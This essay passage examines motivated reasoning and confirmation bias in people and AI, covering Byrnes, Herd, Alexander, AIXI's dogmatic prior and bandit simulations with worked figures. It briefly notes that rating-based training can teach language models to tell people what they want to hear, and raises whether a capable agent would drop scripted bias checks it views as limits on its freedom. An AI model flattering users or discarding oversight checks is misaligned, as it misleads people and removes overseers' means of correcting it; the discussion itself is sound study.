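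The claim about the AI that can't steer its own thinking has less support. It is reasonable to think that a scientist must be able to choose the next experiment, and that an AI that can't would be at a disadvantage. But Byrnes doesn't show that the disadvantage is decisive, and people could choose the AI's questions. GPT-4 is also a dated example, since developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models' reasoning.

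The dilemma also depends on the assumption that intelligence and motivation are inseparable. An AI might use all its intelligence to decide what to learn, but be rewarded in this part of its work only for accurate predictions. Its hopes for the widget would then not affect how it directs its own thinking.

Carl Shulman similarly suggested in a comment that developers could train an AI whose only drive, apart from modelling its data, was to do well in forecasting tournaments or prediction markets. They could also reward it for using the habits of reasoning that lead to good predictions. Byrnes liked the idea of giving an AI a motive to forecast well, but did not want it to be the only one. An agent that cared only about forecasting would have no reason to build a good widget. If it also wanted the widget to work, this desire could compete with its desire to forecast accurately.

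### Could a designer separate planning from fault-finding?

Charlie Steiner, who had commented on drafts of Byrnes's post, made the most direct objection. He doubted that the bias is fundamental, arguing that it is unavoidable only if an AI can't easily adjust how it evaluates thoughts to suit the context, or can't run one train of thought inside another. People have trouble with both, and he jokingly suggested that anyone who could get completely lost in an imagined situation would probably have been eaten by a tiger before having children. But an AI, he argued, could have "adjustable knobs" on its evaluations and could fully simulate a hypothetical line of thought.

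Byrnes took this to mean that a designer could separate planning from fault-finding. The thought that the widget will fail should count against the plan when an AI is planning, but when it is looking for faults, the same thought is a success and deserves more attention. The −5 in the widget example could become +5 during the search. Human brains use the same machinery for both tasks, but perhaps an AI would not have to.

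Byrnes did not rule this out, but his "low-confidence guess" was that it wouldn't work. One reason is that planning and fault-finding may be hard to separate. An engineer might sketch a hinge while imagining how it could jam, and Byrnes suspects that the ability to mix the two like this is important. Another reason is that they compete for time. An agent has to decide when to stop looking for faults and get on with the plan, so it has to compare the value of both on a single scale. The right balance depends on the situation, and he thinks an agent can learn habits flexible enough to handle this, but doubts that programmers could write the rules in advance.

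The point about time does not seem decisive. A company can pay an inspector for every defect he finds, so that he profits from bad news, and still limit his hours by weighing the cost of inspection against its other expenses. The manager may still buy too little inspection because he dreads the reports, but one budget decision should be easier to check than thousands of fleeting thoughts.

The point about mixing is harder to answer, because this arrangement requires the inspector's job to be distinct from the designer's. The two jobs may not be distinct if good engineers switch between them several times in one sentence. That depends on how competent agents think, and the exchange included no evidence that would settle it.

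Byrnes added that if the separation did work, the result would be almost the same as an AI that had learned good habits. This may be true on familiar tasks, but less obviously so on subjects where the AI has never had a reason to learn those habits.

### How an agent could learn to correct itself

People do sometimes look for flaws in their plans, and Byrnes thinks they do this by changing the valence of the search. They can make the prospect of being wrong less unpleasant, for example by not treating their beliefs as part of their identity, or by leaving themselves "a line of retreat" in case a belief turns out to be false. They can also make the search more attractive by taking pride in it or spending time with people who respect those who do it.

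Suppose the widget designer does both. The dread of failure falls from −5 to −2, and pride in being thorough adds 3. With the +1 for the interesting hinge, the thought's valence rises from −4 to +2, so the designer keeps thinking about it. The designer still dislikes failure, and the mechanism that caused the bias is still there.

People often learn this without trying, which is why most don't fool themselves about having packed an umbrella. After getting wet a few times, someone finds the thought of checking the bag more attractive, and eventually they check without effort. Here the same reinforcement learning that can cause motivated reasoning has corrected it. Political beliefs lack this kind of feedback, but Byrnes thinks prediction markets might help a little, since people who bet on false beliefs lose money.

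He expects something similar to happen with AI. He says, only partly as a joke, that an AGI should take classes from CFAR, an organisation that teaches techniques for clearer thinking, and read Julia Galef's book *The Scout Mindset*. A sufficiently smart AI might recognise the value of accurate beliefs and choose to take the classes, or invent the same techniques itself. It would end up with many habits that compensate for the effects of its desires.

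Byrnes's reply to Shulman gives a reason to doubt that this would happen on every subject. He pointed out that people can invent things and found companies while being confidently wrong about religion or politics. So a mind can be very capable without correcting errors that have no immediate consequences for it. An AI might likewise learn to check its engineering carefully but be far less careful about the distant effects of its plans. Byrnes worries that wishful thinking could lead an AI that wanted to create a great future to cause a catastrophe by accident, though he considers this less critical than alignment.

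### Lions, taxes and misapplied reinforcement

The blogger Scott Alexander gives a related explanation in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*. If you go to Lion Country and lions maul you, you should become less likely to go back. But seeing a lion is also unpleasant. If the part of your brain that recognises lions learned from this in the same way, it would stop recognising them, and a lion would eat you. Alexander concludes that reward trains the parts of the brain that choose behaviour, but not the parts that perceive what is there.

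Some tasks require both forming beliefs and choosing actions. A man who thinks he is behind on his taxes has to open his budgeting program to find out, and he dreads doing it. If his thinking about taxes depended entirely on reward, he could train himself to believe that he had paid them, and no letter from the tax authorities would convince him otherwise. Even if it depended on reward only 5 per cent, he might learn not to check. Alexander suggests that motivated reasoning is forming beliefs with mental processes that reward can partly train, though he describes the idea as speculative.

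Alexander and Byrnes explain the failure to check in much the same way, but Alexander thinks reward may also affect how strongly a person updates on an unwelcome fact. For Byrnes, reward affects only what the person looks at and thinks about, and the world-model learns from the result. The difference matters for AI design. If human brains are biased because they handle some questions with the wrong machinery, a designer might fix the problem by keeping the two kinds of machinery separate, which one of Alexander's readers called "the elegant solution". But in Byrnes's account, the brain already has a separate system for learning what is true, and the brain is still biased because the reward-driven system determines what that system learns from.

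Other readers thought reward was enough to explain why we see lions. In *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander quotes a reader called Fox, who pointed out that reinforcement learning compares the actions available in a given situation. If there is a lion, running away is better than staying, so a good learner benefits from knowing that the lion is there. Fox thought people leave tax letters unopened because they hate opening them and underestimate how bad the consequences of ignoring them could be. Another reader suggested that the speed of the feedback makes the difference. Someone who ignores a lion quickly finds out that this was a mistake, whereas someone who ignores a tax letter may not find out for years.

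Alexander replied with a thought experiment about an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day but won't sell until he retires. He feels clever when he sees a green arrow and stupid when he sees a red one. If he dies before selling, he never suffers for misreading an arrow, yet he doesn't start seeing red arrows as green. Alexander took this as evidence that something other than eventual reward keeps vision accurate, although he allowed that the investor might not be able to misread the arrows without damaging the rest of his vision. The example also fits Byrnes's account, in which the investor sees the arrow correctly but may choose not to look on a day when he expects bad news.

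Byrnes suggested in the same discussion that the part of the brain that directs visual attention has its own reward signal, which responds to scary or exciting things instead of to things going well. Noticing a lion is therefore rewarding for that part of the brain. If he is right, evolution has already done for vision roughly what Steiner proposed for an AI, by rewarding one part of the mind for finding bad news. This would show that an agent with desires can have a part that seeks out what the agent fears. But spotting a lion is much simpler than finding a flaw in a design, so the same arrangement may not work for abstract thought.

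Alexander also explains how this fits with the social theories. Trivers gives a reason evolution might favour self-deception, but not a way for genes to produce it. Humans have only about 20,000 genes, and most code for proteins with very basic jobs, such as making a kidney cell's membrane more or less flexible. It would be hard for them to specify a new way of processing information that favours self-serving beliefs. A brain that already learns from reward could develop such beliefs without much extra help. If so, an AI with no history of tribal politics might develop them too, contrary to what Yudkowsky expected in 2001.

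### Language models and scripted checks

Seth Herd, who wrote *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, studied the brain basis of cognitive biases before he turned to AI alignment. He explains motivated reasoning in people much as Byrnes does. A thought that might lead to an unwelcome conclusion feels slightly unpleasant, and the person turns away before consciously considering it.

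But in an online discussion, Herd predicted that language-model agents would have less motivated reasoning than people. Such an agent consists of a language model and a program that repeatedly prompts it to work on a task. Herd thought the agent probably wouldn't choose its thoughts by estimating their value the way a brain does, and it wouldn't have feelings like pride and shame.

He still expected some bias. A language model learns from text by people who engage in motivated reasoning, and it may learn the associations that make confirming evidence easier for those people to recall. Training on people's ratings can also teach a model to tell people what they want to hear. In that case, the raters' wishes distort the model's answers, rather than the model's own.

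Herd suggested that the surrounding program could check for bias. When the agent was about to reach a conclusion, the program would assess whether the conclusion was important enough to examine further. If it was, the program would have the model look for evidence against the conclusion, ideally as much as the model had already considered in favour. These checks would require extra computation, so Herd expected developers to use them only for important answers. They could also overcorrect, because nobody would know exactly how biased the model had been.

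Another participant asked why this would work better than a note on a person's desk telling them to spend ten minutes on the opposing evidence. Herd replied that a person has to care enough to make a habit of it, while a program can run the check automatically.

The other participant then raised a harder problem. Developers would presumably train the whole system, including the checks. Training would push against the checks if they made the system perform worse, and if they improved its performance, the model should learn to do something similar without them. Herd was not sure developers would train the whole system together, and he thought occasional checks would do little harm to its performance.

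This objection is strongest if developers reward the system for being right. If they reward it for pleasing people, training might discourage a check that made its answers more accurate but less welcome. A developer who wanted accuracy would then have good reason to keep the check as a fixed part of the program.

### Degree, cost and where the correction sits

Byrnes claims only that a capable AI would have some bias, and Herd expects some even in language-model agents. Steiner doubts that the bias is fundamental, but he doesn't claim to have a design without it. None of the three is certain that a capable AI would be free of bias, or that it would be badly biased, so showing that an AI has a slight bias would do little to resolve their disagreement.

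A slight bias could still lead an AI to a wrong conclusion if its effects accumulated over a long piece of reasoning. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Herd roughly estimates how much biases compound in people. He treats the framing, selection, evaluation and memory of evidence as separate stages whose biases multiply, and includes further biases from other people at each stage. When evenly balanced evidence would leave an unbiased person 50 per cent confident, he estimates that a typical thinker would be 86 per cent confident and a very careful one 58 per cent. He stresses that several of the inputs are guesses.

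The writers also expect different drawbacks. Byrnes thinks that an AI whose desires had no effect on its beliefs would be much less capable, which is a reason to accept the bias and correct for it. Herd's correction takes extra computation each time the program uses it. If Steiner is right, most of the effort might go into designing a more flexible way to evaluate thoughts. None of them has measured these drawbacks, so it isn't clear which approach would have the smallest.

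They would also put the correction in different places, so it could miss different errors. Steiner would build it into the way the AI evaluates its thoughts, so it might work on unfamiliar subjects as well as familiar ones. Byrnes would rely on habits the AI learns, which can adapt to circumstances but may be weak where mistakes have no quick consequences. Herd's program could check a political claim as readily as a claim about an umbrella, but only if it recognised the claim as important. He was also unsure whether a much more capable agent would want to keep the checks, since it might see them either as a valued part of itself or as an outside limit on its freedom of thought.

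## What mathematics says about reasoning without bias

For Byrnes, bias is a side effect of a useful ability. *Biases are engines of cognition* (2022), a short essay from the London AI company Conjecture, makes a much stronger claim. It argues that evolution could exploit regularities in the world one at a time far more easily than it could produce reasoning from first principles. Each cognitive bias exploits one of these regularities, and enough biases together made a general intelligence. If this is right, removing the biases would also remove the intelligence.

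The essay's examples are less alarming. People decide by intuition whom to trust, then learn by copying them. Darwin built his theory from the similarities between species and a vague idea that the world was very old, without knowing the molecular mechanisms. These are shortcuts and educated guesses, and neither example involves discounting evidence because it contradicts a belief. So Conjecture seems to use "bias" to mean whatever lets a mind go beyond its data. Mathematics supports the claim in that sense, but the claim needs a separate argument to cover confirmation bias.

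### Why every learner needs assumptions

In machine learning, "bias" often means inductive bias. The computer scientists Gordon and Desjardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than strict consistency with the examples. A small example shows why a learner needs it.

A forager sorts berries by colour (red or blue) and size (small or large). Each of the four kinds is either safe or poisonous, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules. She has learned that both sizes of red berry are poisonous and that small blue berries are safe. That leaves two rules, which differ only on large blue berries, and nothing she has seen can settle which is right. If she assumes that only one feature matters, it has to be colour, so she concludes that large blue berries are safe.

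Her assumption helps only if the world tends to work that way. If all 16 rules were equally likely, she would be right about the large blue berry half the time, no better than tossing a coin. In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved a general version of this, known as the no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that all learners do equally well on cases they haven't seen when averaged over every possible rule with equal weight. A learner can do better than chance only if the world has some pattern and the learner's assumptions fit it.

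But the forager needs her assumption only for berries she hasn't tried. If she eats a large blue berry and falls ill, she has learned something about that berry, and the theorem gives her no reason to blame her breakfast instead. Gordon and Desjardins think evaluating and selecting biases is a critical task for an intelligent system. A system could hardly do this if it explained away every sign that one of its assumptions was wrong.

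Bhui suggests in *Ambiguity and confirmation bias in reward learning* that confirmation bias might be an inductive bias when an outcome is ambiguous. The learner fills in the unclear outcome with what it already believes, much as statisticians fill gaps in a data set, and this may speed up learning. But the result depends heavily on how the learner fills the gaps. Suppose a diner has had nine good meals and one bad one at a restaurant, followed by ten that she can't make up her mind about. If she counts each of the ten as nine-tenths of a good meal, her estimate stays at 90 per cent. If she counts them all as good, it rises to 19 out of 20, or 95 per cent, and she has become more confident without any new information.

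### When a biased rule predicts better

A learner with very little data can sometimes do better with a biased rule than with an unbiased one. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton used this fact to defend rules of thumb in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009). In statistics, the bias of an estimate is the gap between its average value and the truth, and its variance measures how much it jumps around from one sample to the next. Both contribute to the error:

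expected squared error = bias² + variance

A café owner opens a new branch that will sell 110 coffees a day on average, but she doesn't know that. Her other branches average 100, and daily sales vary with a standard deviation of 30. After three days, she could use the average of those days as her estimate. This estimate has no bias, but its variance is 30² ÷ 3 = 300. Or she could take the midpoint between that average and 100. This estimate would average 105, a bias of 5, but its variance would be only 75. Its expected squared error, the squared bias plus the variance, is 25 + 75 = 100, compared with 300 for the unbiased estimate.

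After ninety days the plain average becomes the more accurate estimate, with an error of 10 against 25 + 2.5 = 27.5 for the midpoint. The midpoint also does badly if the new branch is very different from the others. If the branch really sold 150 a day, the midpoint's error after three days would be 25² + 75 = 700, against 300 for the plain average.

Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the same thing with daily temperatures in London. A curve with more bends fits a small sample of days better, but past a certain number of bends it predicts the remaining days worse, because it also fits the random variation in the sample. They think this is why a simple rule that ignores most of the available information can beat a complex one.

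The café owner treats all the days alike, although taking the midpoint may look stubborn because it pulls her estimate back towards what she already believed. Measured from the branch's true average of 110, a day with 140 sales raises her estimate as much as a day with 80 lowers it. An owner with confirmation bias would explain away surprising days, for example by blaming a street festival, and accept days near 100 without question. Nothing in the formula justifies this. She should also rely less on the figure of 100 as the days go by, and Bayes' rule does this automatically if she states how sure of it she was at the start.

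### An ideal learner that never opens the door

More data won't help a learner that decides not to collect it. The clearest case is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that the AI theorist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes, and gives each a prior weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It drops programs that conflict with its experience and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over its whole future.

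No computer could run AIXI in full. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes it as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm. It also wouldn't be the best agent for every purpose. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, and that agents with some built-in knowledge of the Earth would do better here.

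The length of a program depends on the programming language, so AIXI's prior does too. The choice of language would hardly matter if AIXI only had to predict a sequence, because a different language adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice can matter greatly for an agent that acts. They construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI stick to almost any chosen habit.

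Take a robot in a room where it earns a reward of 0.1 at every step, on a scale from 0 to 1. Outside the door it would earn 1 at every step. But the robot starts out about 95 per cent sure that it lives in a world exactly like the ordinary one, except that opening the door would end all reward for ever. The remaining 5 per cent covers everything else. Even if the robot were sure that an ordinary door led to the maximum reward, it would reckon the value of opening this one as

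(0.95 × 0) + (0.05 × 1) = 0.05

Staying is worth 0.1, so the robot stays. While the door is shut, both kinds of world produce the same observations, so the likelihood ratio is always 1. After a million steps, the robot is still 95 per cent sure that the door leads to ruin. It would open the door only if it expected less than 0.05 from staying.

The robot uses Bayes' rule perfectly and has no wish for the door to be dangerous. It keeps its false belief only because its beliefs affect its actions and its actions determine what it sees. The woman who leaves the opposing article unread also avoids evidence, but she fears she might come to doubt her belief, while the robot expects danger behind the door. Byrnes named AIXItl, a simplified version of AIXI, as an agent that can't steer its own thinking. The robot's case shows that an agent that controls only its actions can also protect a false belief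 from the evidence.

Leike and Hutter designed the dogmatic prior to cause problems, and a sensible designer wouldn't choose it. But they also argue more generally that acting on a prior of this type leads to too little exploration. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take, so its initial bias can last indefinitely.

Leike and Hutter mention some remedies, including an extra component that makes the agent explore. A robot that tried every door once would discover its mistake immediately if it had wrongly feared one, but it would lose everything if the door were as dangerous as it feared. Leike and Hutter also prove that, for any policy, a rival that does better in one computable environment does worse in another. So even with unlimited computing power, an agent needs some prior idea of how dangerous exploration is.

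### Distrusting a source without being biased

Assumptions about sources are just as necessary, and they make fair reasoning look biased. A reader picks up an unfamiliar newspaper. She thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it is reliable and always reports the truth, and a 40 per cent chance that it guesses at random. She is 90 per cent sure of some claim, H, and the newspaper reports that H is false.

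If H is true, only a guessing newspaper could have printed this report, and it would do so half the time, so the probability of the report is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If H is false, a reliable newspaper would certainly print it and a guessing one would print it half the time, so the probability is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The likelihood ratio is therefore ¼, as it was for the manager whose delivery failed, and her probability for H also falls from 0.9 to 0.69.

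The report also changes her opinion of the newspaper. There are four possibilities, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each one:

| Possibility | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| H is true, newspaper reliable | 0.54 | 0 |
| H is true, newspaper guessing | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| H is false, newspaper reliable | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| H is false, newspaper guessing | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Her trust in the newspaper has dropped from 0.6 to 0.23. Another reader starts with the same trust but gives H a probability of only 0.1. After the same report, his probability for H falls to 0.03 and his trust rises to 0.73.

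Neither of these two people has made a mistake, though to an observer they would seem to be rating the newspaper by whether it agreed with them, which psychologists often call biased evaluation. Both multiplied their odds by the same ¼, which satisfies Kahan's requirement that the likelihood ratio not depend on what a person already thinks. They disagree about the newspaper because they started with different views of H, and a source that contradicts something probable is probably unreliable.

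Readers can easily go wrong here by doing the steps in the wrong order. Suppose the first reader lowers her trust to 0.23, then uses this lower figure to decide how much the report should count. She now thinks the newspaper would print "not H" with probability 0.385 if H were true and 0.615 if it were false. This makes the report only 1.6 times as likely if H is false as if H is true, when the correct figure is 4. She has used her belief in H to discredit the report, then discounted the report as evidence against H. As a result, her probability for H falls only to 0.85, the same figure reached by the colleague who was too forgiving of the supplier.

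Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues (2024), in *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning*, trace this idea to a 1979 study by Lord, Ross and Lepper. Lord and his colleagues thought it reasonable to interpret new evidence in light of past knowledge, but objected when people then used that interpretation to strengthen the belief that had guided it. Gerber and Green later wrote this error as a formula, in which a politician's supporters reduce the weight of any evidence of corruption by a fixed factor before applying Bayes' rule.

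### Forgetting the reason for distrust

In Pilgrim and colleagues' model, people don't make that error. They update their belief and their trust together, so they handle the first report correctly, but they start to make mistakes with the second.

After one report, the first reader's beliefs about H and the newspaper are linked. If H is true, the newspaper must be guessing, whereas if H is false, it is probably reliable. She needs to remember this link to give the next report its proper weight. If she remembers only that H has a probability of 0.69 and that the newspaper has a 0.23 probability of being reliable, she will treat her distrust of the newspaper as unrelated to H. The table shows what happens if the newspaper keeps reporting "not H", assuming that a guessing newspaper makes a fresh guess each time.

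| Reports of "not H" | H, link remembered | Trust, link remembered | H, link forgotten | Trust, link forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

If she remembers the link, her trust in the newspaper recovers after the second report. A newspaper that guessed at random would be unlikely to give the same answer every time, and she loses her reason for distrusting this one as she loses confidence in H. If she forgets the link, her trust stays low. After five reports she still gives H more than twice the probability she should, and she dismisses a newspaper that is probably reliable.

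Forgetting makes the second reader too credulous. The second report should make both readers multiply the odds against H by 1.75. The first reader multiplies them by 1.6, which is slightly too little, but the second now trusts the newspaper so much that he multiplies them by 6.4. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Bob tells his neighbour Alice every week that vaccines are dangerous. Each warning makes her a little more worried about vaccines and a little more impressed by Bob, until she believes both that vaccines are dangerous and that Bob is an expert, without noticing that each belief rests largely on the other.

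In the simulations, a reliable source told the truth 75 per cent of the time and an unreliable one 50 per cent, which was enough to produce several forms of confirmation bias. For example, two forgetful agents gave a hypothesis probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 but trusted the sources equally. Both received evidence for one side from one source, then evidence for the other side from another, and both became more extreme in their views. Earlier models could produce this result in perfect reasoners only if the reasoners also started with different background beliefs, such as different levels of trust in scientists. The forgetful agents also expected to learn more from sources that agreed with them, so an agent that chose its reading only for the information would still have preferred a source that agreed with it.

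In these simulations, persistent contrary evidence eventually persuaded the forgetful agents despite their bias, because an unreliable source did nothing worse than guess. If the agents had thought a source might consistently lie, their distrust could have kept growing.

Pilgrim and colleagues suggest that a mind forgets the link because there would otherwise be too many combinations to track. One claim and one source have only four combinations, but 300 yes-or-no questions have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Treating the questions as independent requires only 600 numbers. The researchers expect artificial agents with large world-models to face the same problem.

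This is a good argument that confirmation bias could arise in a mind with no desires and nobody to persuade. But the benefit comes from saving memory, not from the bias, and a mind doesn't have to save memory everywhere. Someone who lays all five reports on a table and considers them together will arrive at 0.16. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest that a mind could keep track of links within small groups of beliefs. A machine could remember how its opinion of a newspaper depends on the newspaper's main claims, and forget how it depends on the weather. It could also store old reports and reread them when a decision is important. Some bias would probably remain on minor questions, where the extra storage hadn't seemed worthwhile.

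Some evidence suggests that people are less biased when they see all the information at once. In an experiment by Carlson and colleagues, people choosing between two restaurants preferred the one whose best feature came first when they read the features one at a time, but not when the features appeared together on a page. In a mock election run by Redlawsk, people who judged candidates as they went along liked their favourite more after reading something bad about that candidate. People he had told to memorise the information and expect to justify their choice liked their favourite less.

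Both results fit the model, but neither shows that forgotten links are the cause. Carlson and colleagues thought that an early preference distorts how people interpret later information, which would also explain the restaurant result. Redlawsk thought that people who had to justify their choice tried harder to be accurate.

### Choosing a source that agrees

So far, no one has chosen which newspaper arrives. When people can choose, they often pick a source that shares their view, and this isn't always a mistake. *Is the confirmation bias really a bias* argues that the best use of limited time and resources can require looking for confirming evidence. Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026), in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, derive a formula for how strongly people should favor sources that share their view.

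They imagine someone who wants to know whether energy prices will rise and can consult newspapers with every possible editorial slant. They give each newspaper an angle θ, and give the two hypotheses the angles θ₁ and θ₂. If hypothesis k is true, the probability that the newspaper answers "yes" is

cos²((θ − θₖ) ÷ 2)

A newspaper at the same angle as the true hypothesis always answers "yes", and the probability falls as the angles move apart. If the reader gives hypothesis 2 a probability of p, the newspaper that leaves her least likely to choose the wrong hypothesis is at the angle

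θ* = arctan[(p sin θ₂ − (1 − p) sin θ₁) ÷ (p cos θ₂ − (1 − p) cos θ₁)]

In the main example, hypothesis 1 is at 112.5 degrees and hypothesis 2 is at 67.5. A reader with no preference should choose the newspaper at 0 degrees, which points to the right hypothesis 69 per cent of the time whichever one is true. If she gives hypothesis 2 a probability of 0.7, the best newspaper is at 44 degrees. If she gives it 0.9, the best newspaper is at about 63 degrees, very close to the hypothesis she favours.

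This is because only the friendly newspaper could change her choice. When she gives her hypothesis a probability of 0.9, a "yes" from the friendly newspaper raises it only to 0.92, but a "no" cuts it to 0.08, because that newspaper would almost never answer "no" if her hypothesis were true. A "no" from the neutral newspaper would lower the probability only to 0.80. She would choose hypothesis 2 whatever the neutral newspaper said, so reading it couldn't save her from a mistake.

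Choosing the friendly newspaper therefore makes sense only if she gives an unwelcome answer its full weight, since she would gain nothing by reading it if she explained away the "no". Her choice resembles the positive test strategy more than biased interpretation. Her reason also differs from that of people who read a friendly newspaper because it will never upset them.

The formula assumes, unusually, that the newspapers follow the probability rules of quantum theory. Under these rules, unlike those of ordinary probability, no list could give the chance of every combination of answers from all the newspapers, and the order in which someone reads two newspapers can change what they end up believing. Brody and colleagues point to studies in which the order of questions changes people's answers, but they don't require the brain to be a quantum computer. They derive the cosine rule from a principle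 of changing one's beliefs as little as the evidence allows, and they don't test whether newspapers or readers follow it.

They claim two large advantages for this way of choosing evidence. One is that the reader can forget every answer except the latest, but an ordinary Bayesian can also forget past answers if she records her current probability.

The other advantage is that the chance of error falls exponentially with the number of answers. With even prior odds and the angles above, the chance is 31 per cent after one answer and about 5 per cent after ten. Brody and colleagues contrast this with a single fixed source for which the error falls very slowly. However, that source answers "yes" 47 per cent of the time under one hypothesis and 58 per cent under the other, so its answers barely distinguish the two. By ordinary statistics, the error would also fall exponentially if the reader kept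 consulting the neutral newspaper at 0 degrees and its answers were independent. In the long run she would need about twice as many answers, which is a real disadvantage but a much smaller one than Brody and colleagues' comparison suggests.

The lean towards friendly sources can also disappear when there are few to choose from. Brody and colleagues consider a reader who gives her favoured hypothesis a probability of 0.7 and has only two newspapers, one nearer that hypothesis and one nearer the other. The friendly newspaper gives her a lower chance of error, 27 per cent compared with 30, but the unfriendly one gives her almost twice as much information. She should read the friendly one if she has to decide today, and the unfriendly one if she wants to learn as much as possible from one newspaper.

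They also assume that no source is trying to deceive her, and they warn that this is often false in social matters. A newspaper that wanted to keep her loyal could answer "yes" every time. She would be consulting it because she expected it to answer "no" if she were wrong, so she would not get the warning she was relying on.

Conjecture is therefore right that a mind can't learn without assumptions, including assumptions about which sources to trust and which tests are worth the risk. But a mind can rely on assumptions without discounting evidence against its beliefs. The forager, the café owner and the reader with the friendly newspaper all rely on assumptions, and they do best when they give surprising evidence the weight it deserves.

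## Simulated learners with and without confirmation bias

Giving evidence its full weight makes estimates more accurate, but an agent usually uses accurate estimates to get something else it wants. In several computer simulations, learners that discounted evidence against their own choices collected more reward than learners that weighed all evidence equally. If the same is true of real minds, removing the bias would remove something useful too.

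### Two slot machines

Most of these simulations use a two-armed bandit, a repeated choice between two options whose payoffs the learner doesn't know. For example, one slot machine might pay out a coin 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent. Each round, the learner plays one machine and then sees the results of both.

The learner keeps an estimate of how often each machine pays, and after every round it corrects the estimate by a fraction of the prediction error, as in any reinforcement learning:

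new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (payoff − old estimate)

The payoff is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

An unbiased learner uses the same learning rate for every result. A learner with confirmation bias uses a higher rate, say 0.3, for results that support its choice (wins on the machine it played and losses on the other), and a lower rate, say 0.1, for results that count against it. Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) fitted this rule to people's choices in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*. The rule favours the learner's latest choice rather than its beliefs, so a learner that plays the machine it rates lower still learns more from a win there than from a loss. But learners mostly play the machine they rate higher, so this rarely matters.

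Suppose the biased learner has settled on the better machine. Its estimate V stops drifting when the average rise from wins equals the average fall from losses:

0.6 × 0.3 × (1 − V) = 0.4 × 0.1 × V

This gives V = 0.18 ÷ 0.22, or about 0.82. The same calculation gives 0.18 for the machine it doesn't play. An unbiased learner's estimates average 0.6 and 0.4, so the biased learner overestimates the machine it plays and underestimates the other, but still ranks them correctly.

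If early luck leads the biased learner to settle on the worse machine, it rates that machine at 0.67 and the better one at 0.33. The error persists because the learner now discounts losses on its own machine and wins on the other. Starting from those averages, it would still switch after three rounds in a row in which its machine lost and the other won, which has about a 5 per cent chance of happening in any three rounds. A learner on the better machine would need five such rounds in a row to switch, which has about a 1 in 10,000 chance.

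Smaller learning rates make the trap much harder to escape. With rates of 0.03 and 0.01, the averages are the same, but the learner on the worse machine would need 29 such rounds in a row, or a longer run of mostly bad luck.

Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022), in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how strong the bias must be for the trap to exist. If the better machine pays with probability p₁ and the worse one with probability p₂, and the learner always plays the machine it rates higher, the higher rate divided by the lower must exceed

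√[(1/p₂ − 1) ÷ (1/p₁ − 1)]

For these two machines the limit is 1.5, and the learner with rates of 0.3 and 0.1 has a ratio of 3. A learner just under the limit would rate the better machine at about 0.69 and the worse one at 0.31, which nearly doubles the true gap but doesn't leave the learner permanently stuck. The limit is 9 for machines that pay 90 and 10 per cent of the time, but only about 1.2 for machines that pay 55 and 45. So a biased learner is most likely to get stuck when the machines are nearly equal and choosing the worse one loses little. But it can't choose a safe ratio in advance, because it doesn't know the odds.

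### Why wrong estimates can earn more

A learner that always played the machine it rated higher would gain nothing from exaggerating the gap, since 0.51 against 0.49 would lead to the same choice as 0.82 against 0.18. The exaggeration helps only because the simulated learners sometimes play the machine they rate lower. A common formula for this is

probability of playing the higher-rated machine = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap ÷ temperature))

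where the temperature sets how noisy the choices are. With a temperature of 0.1, the unbiased learner's gap of 0.2 leads it to play the better machine 88 per cent of the time. The biased learner's gap of 0.64 raises this to 99.8 per cent. Over 100 rounds, that is about 60 coins for the biased learner and 58 for the unbiased one. These figures are rough because real estimates go up and down from round to round.

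Lefebvre and colleagues ran the full simulation with 45 pairs of machines, trying every combination of learning rates from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. They included an unbiased learner that averaged everything it had seen, which is the best method when the odds never change and choices have no noise. Over 1,024 rounds without noise, this learner beat the best biased one by about 0.2 per cent. When choices were noisy, with temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the biased learner won by 1.6, 4.6 and 5.5 per cent.

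The comparison favoured the biased learner somewhat, because Lefebvre and colleagues gave it the best pair of rates for each level of noise. The best rates were 0.15 and 0.05 at a temperature of 0.1, and 0.35 and 0.05 at a temperature of 0.3. Without rates tuned to the noise in its choices, a learner could easily have too much bias or too little.

When choices were noisy, the biased learners also did better than learners with a single constant rate if the machines swapped odds once or three times, if the odds drifted, or if there were more than two machines. The advantage disappeared in the shortest sequences and when choices were so noisy that estimates hardly affected them. Without noise, no biased pair of rates did significantly better than the best single rate in any of the four environments. Lefebvre and colleagues report that two other groups, Chambon and colleagues and Tarantola and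 colleagues, found similar results using noise levels estimated from their human participants.

In another simulation, the learners took longer to decide when they gave the machines similar ratings. The biased learners decided faster, so even a bias strong enough to reduce their wins per round could increase their wins per minute. Lefebvre and colleagues caution that this may hold only where rewards outweigh penalties.

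### What the exaggeration costs

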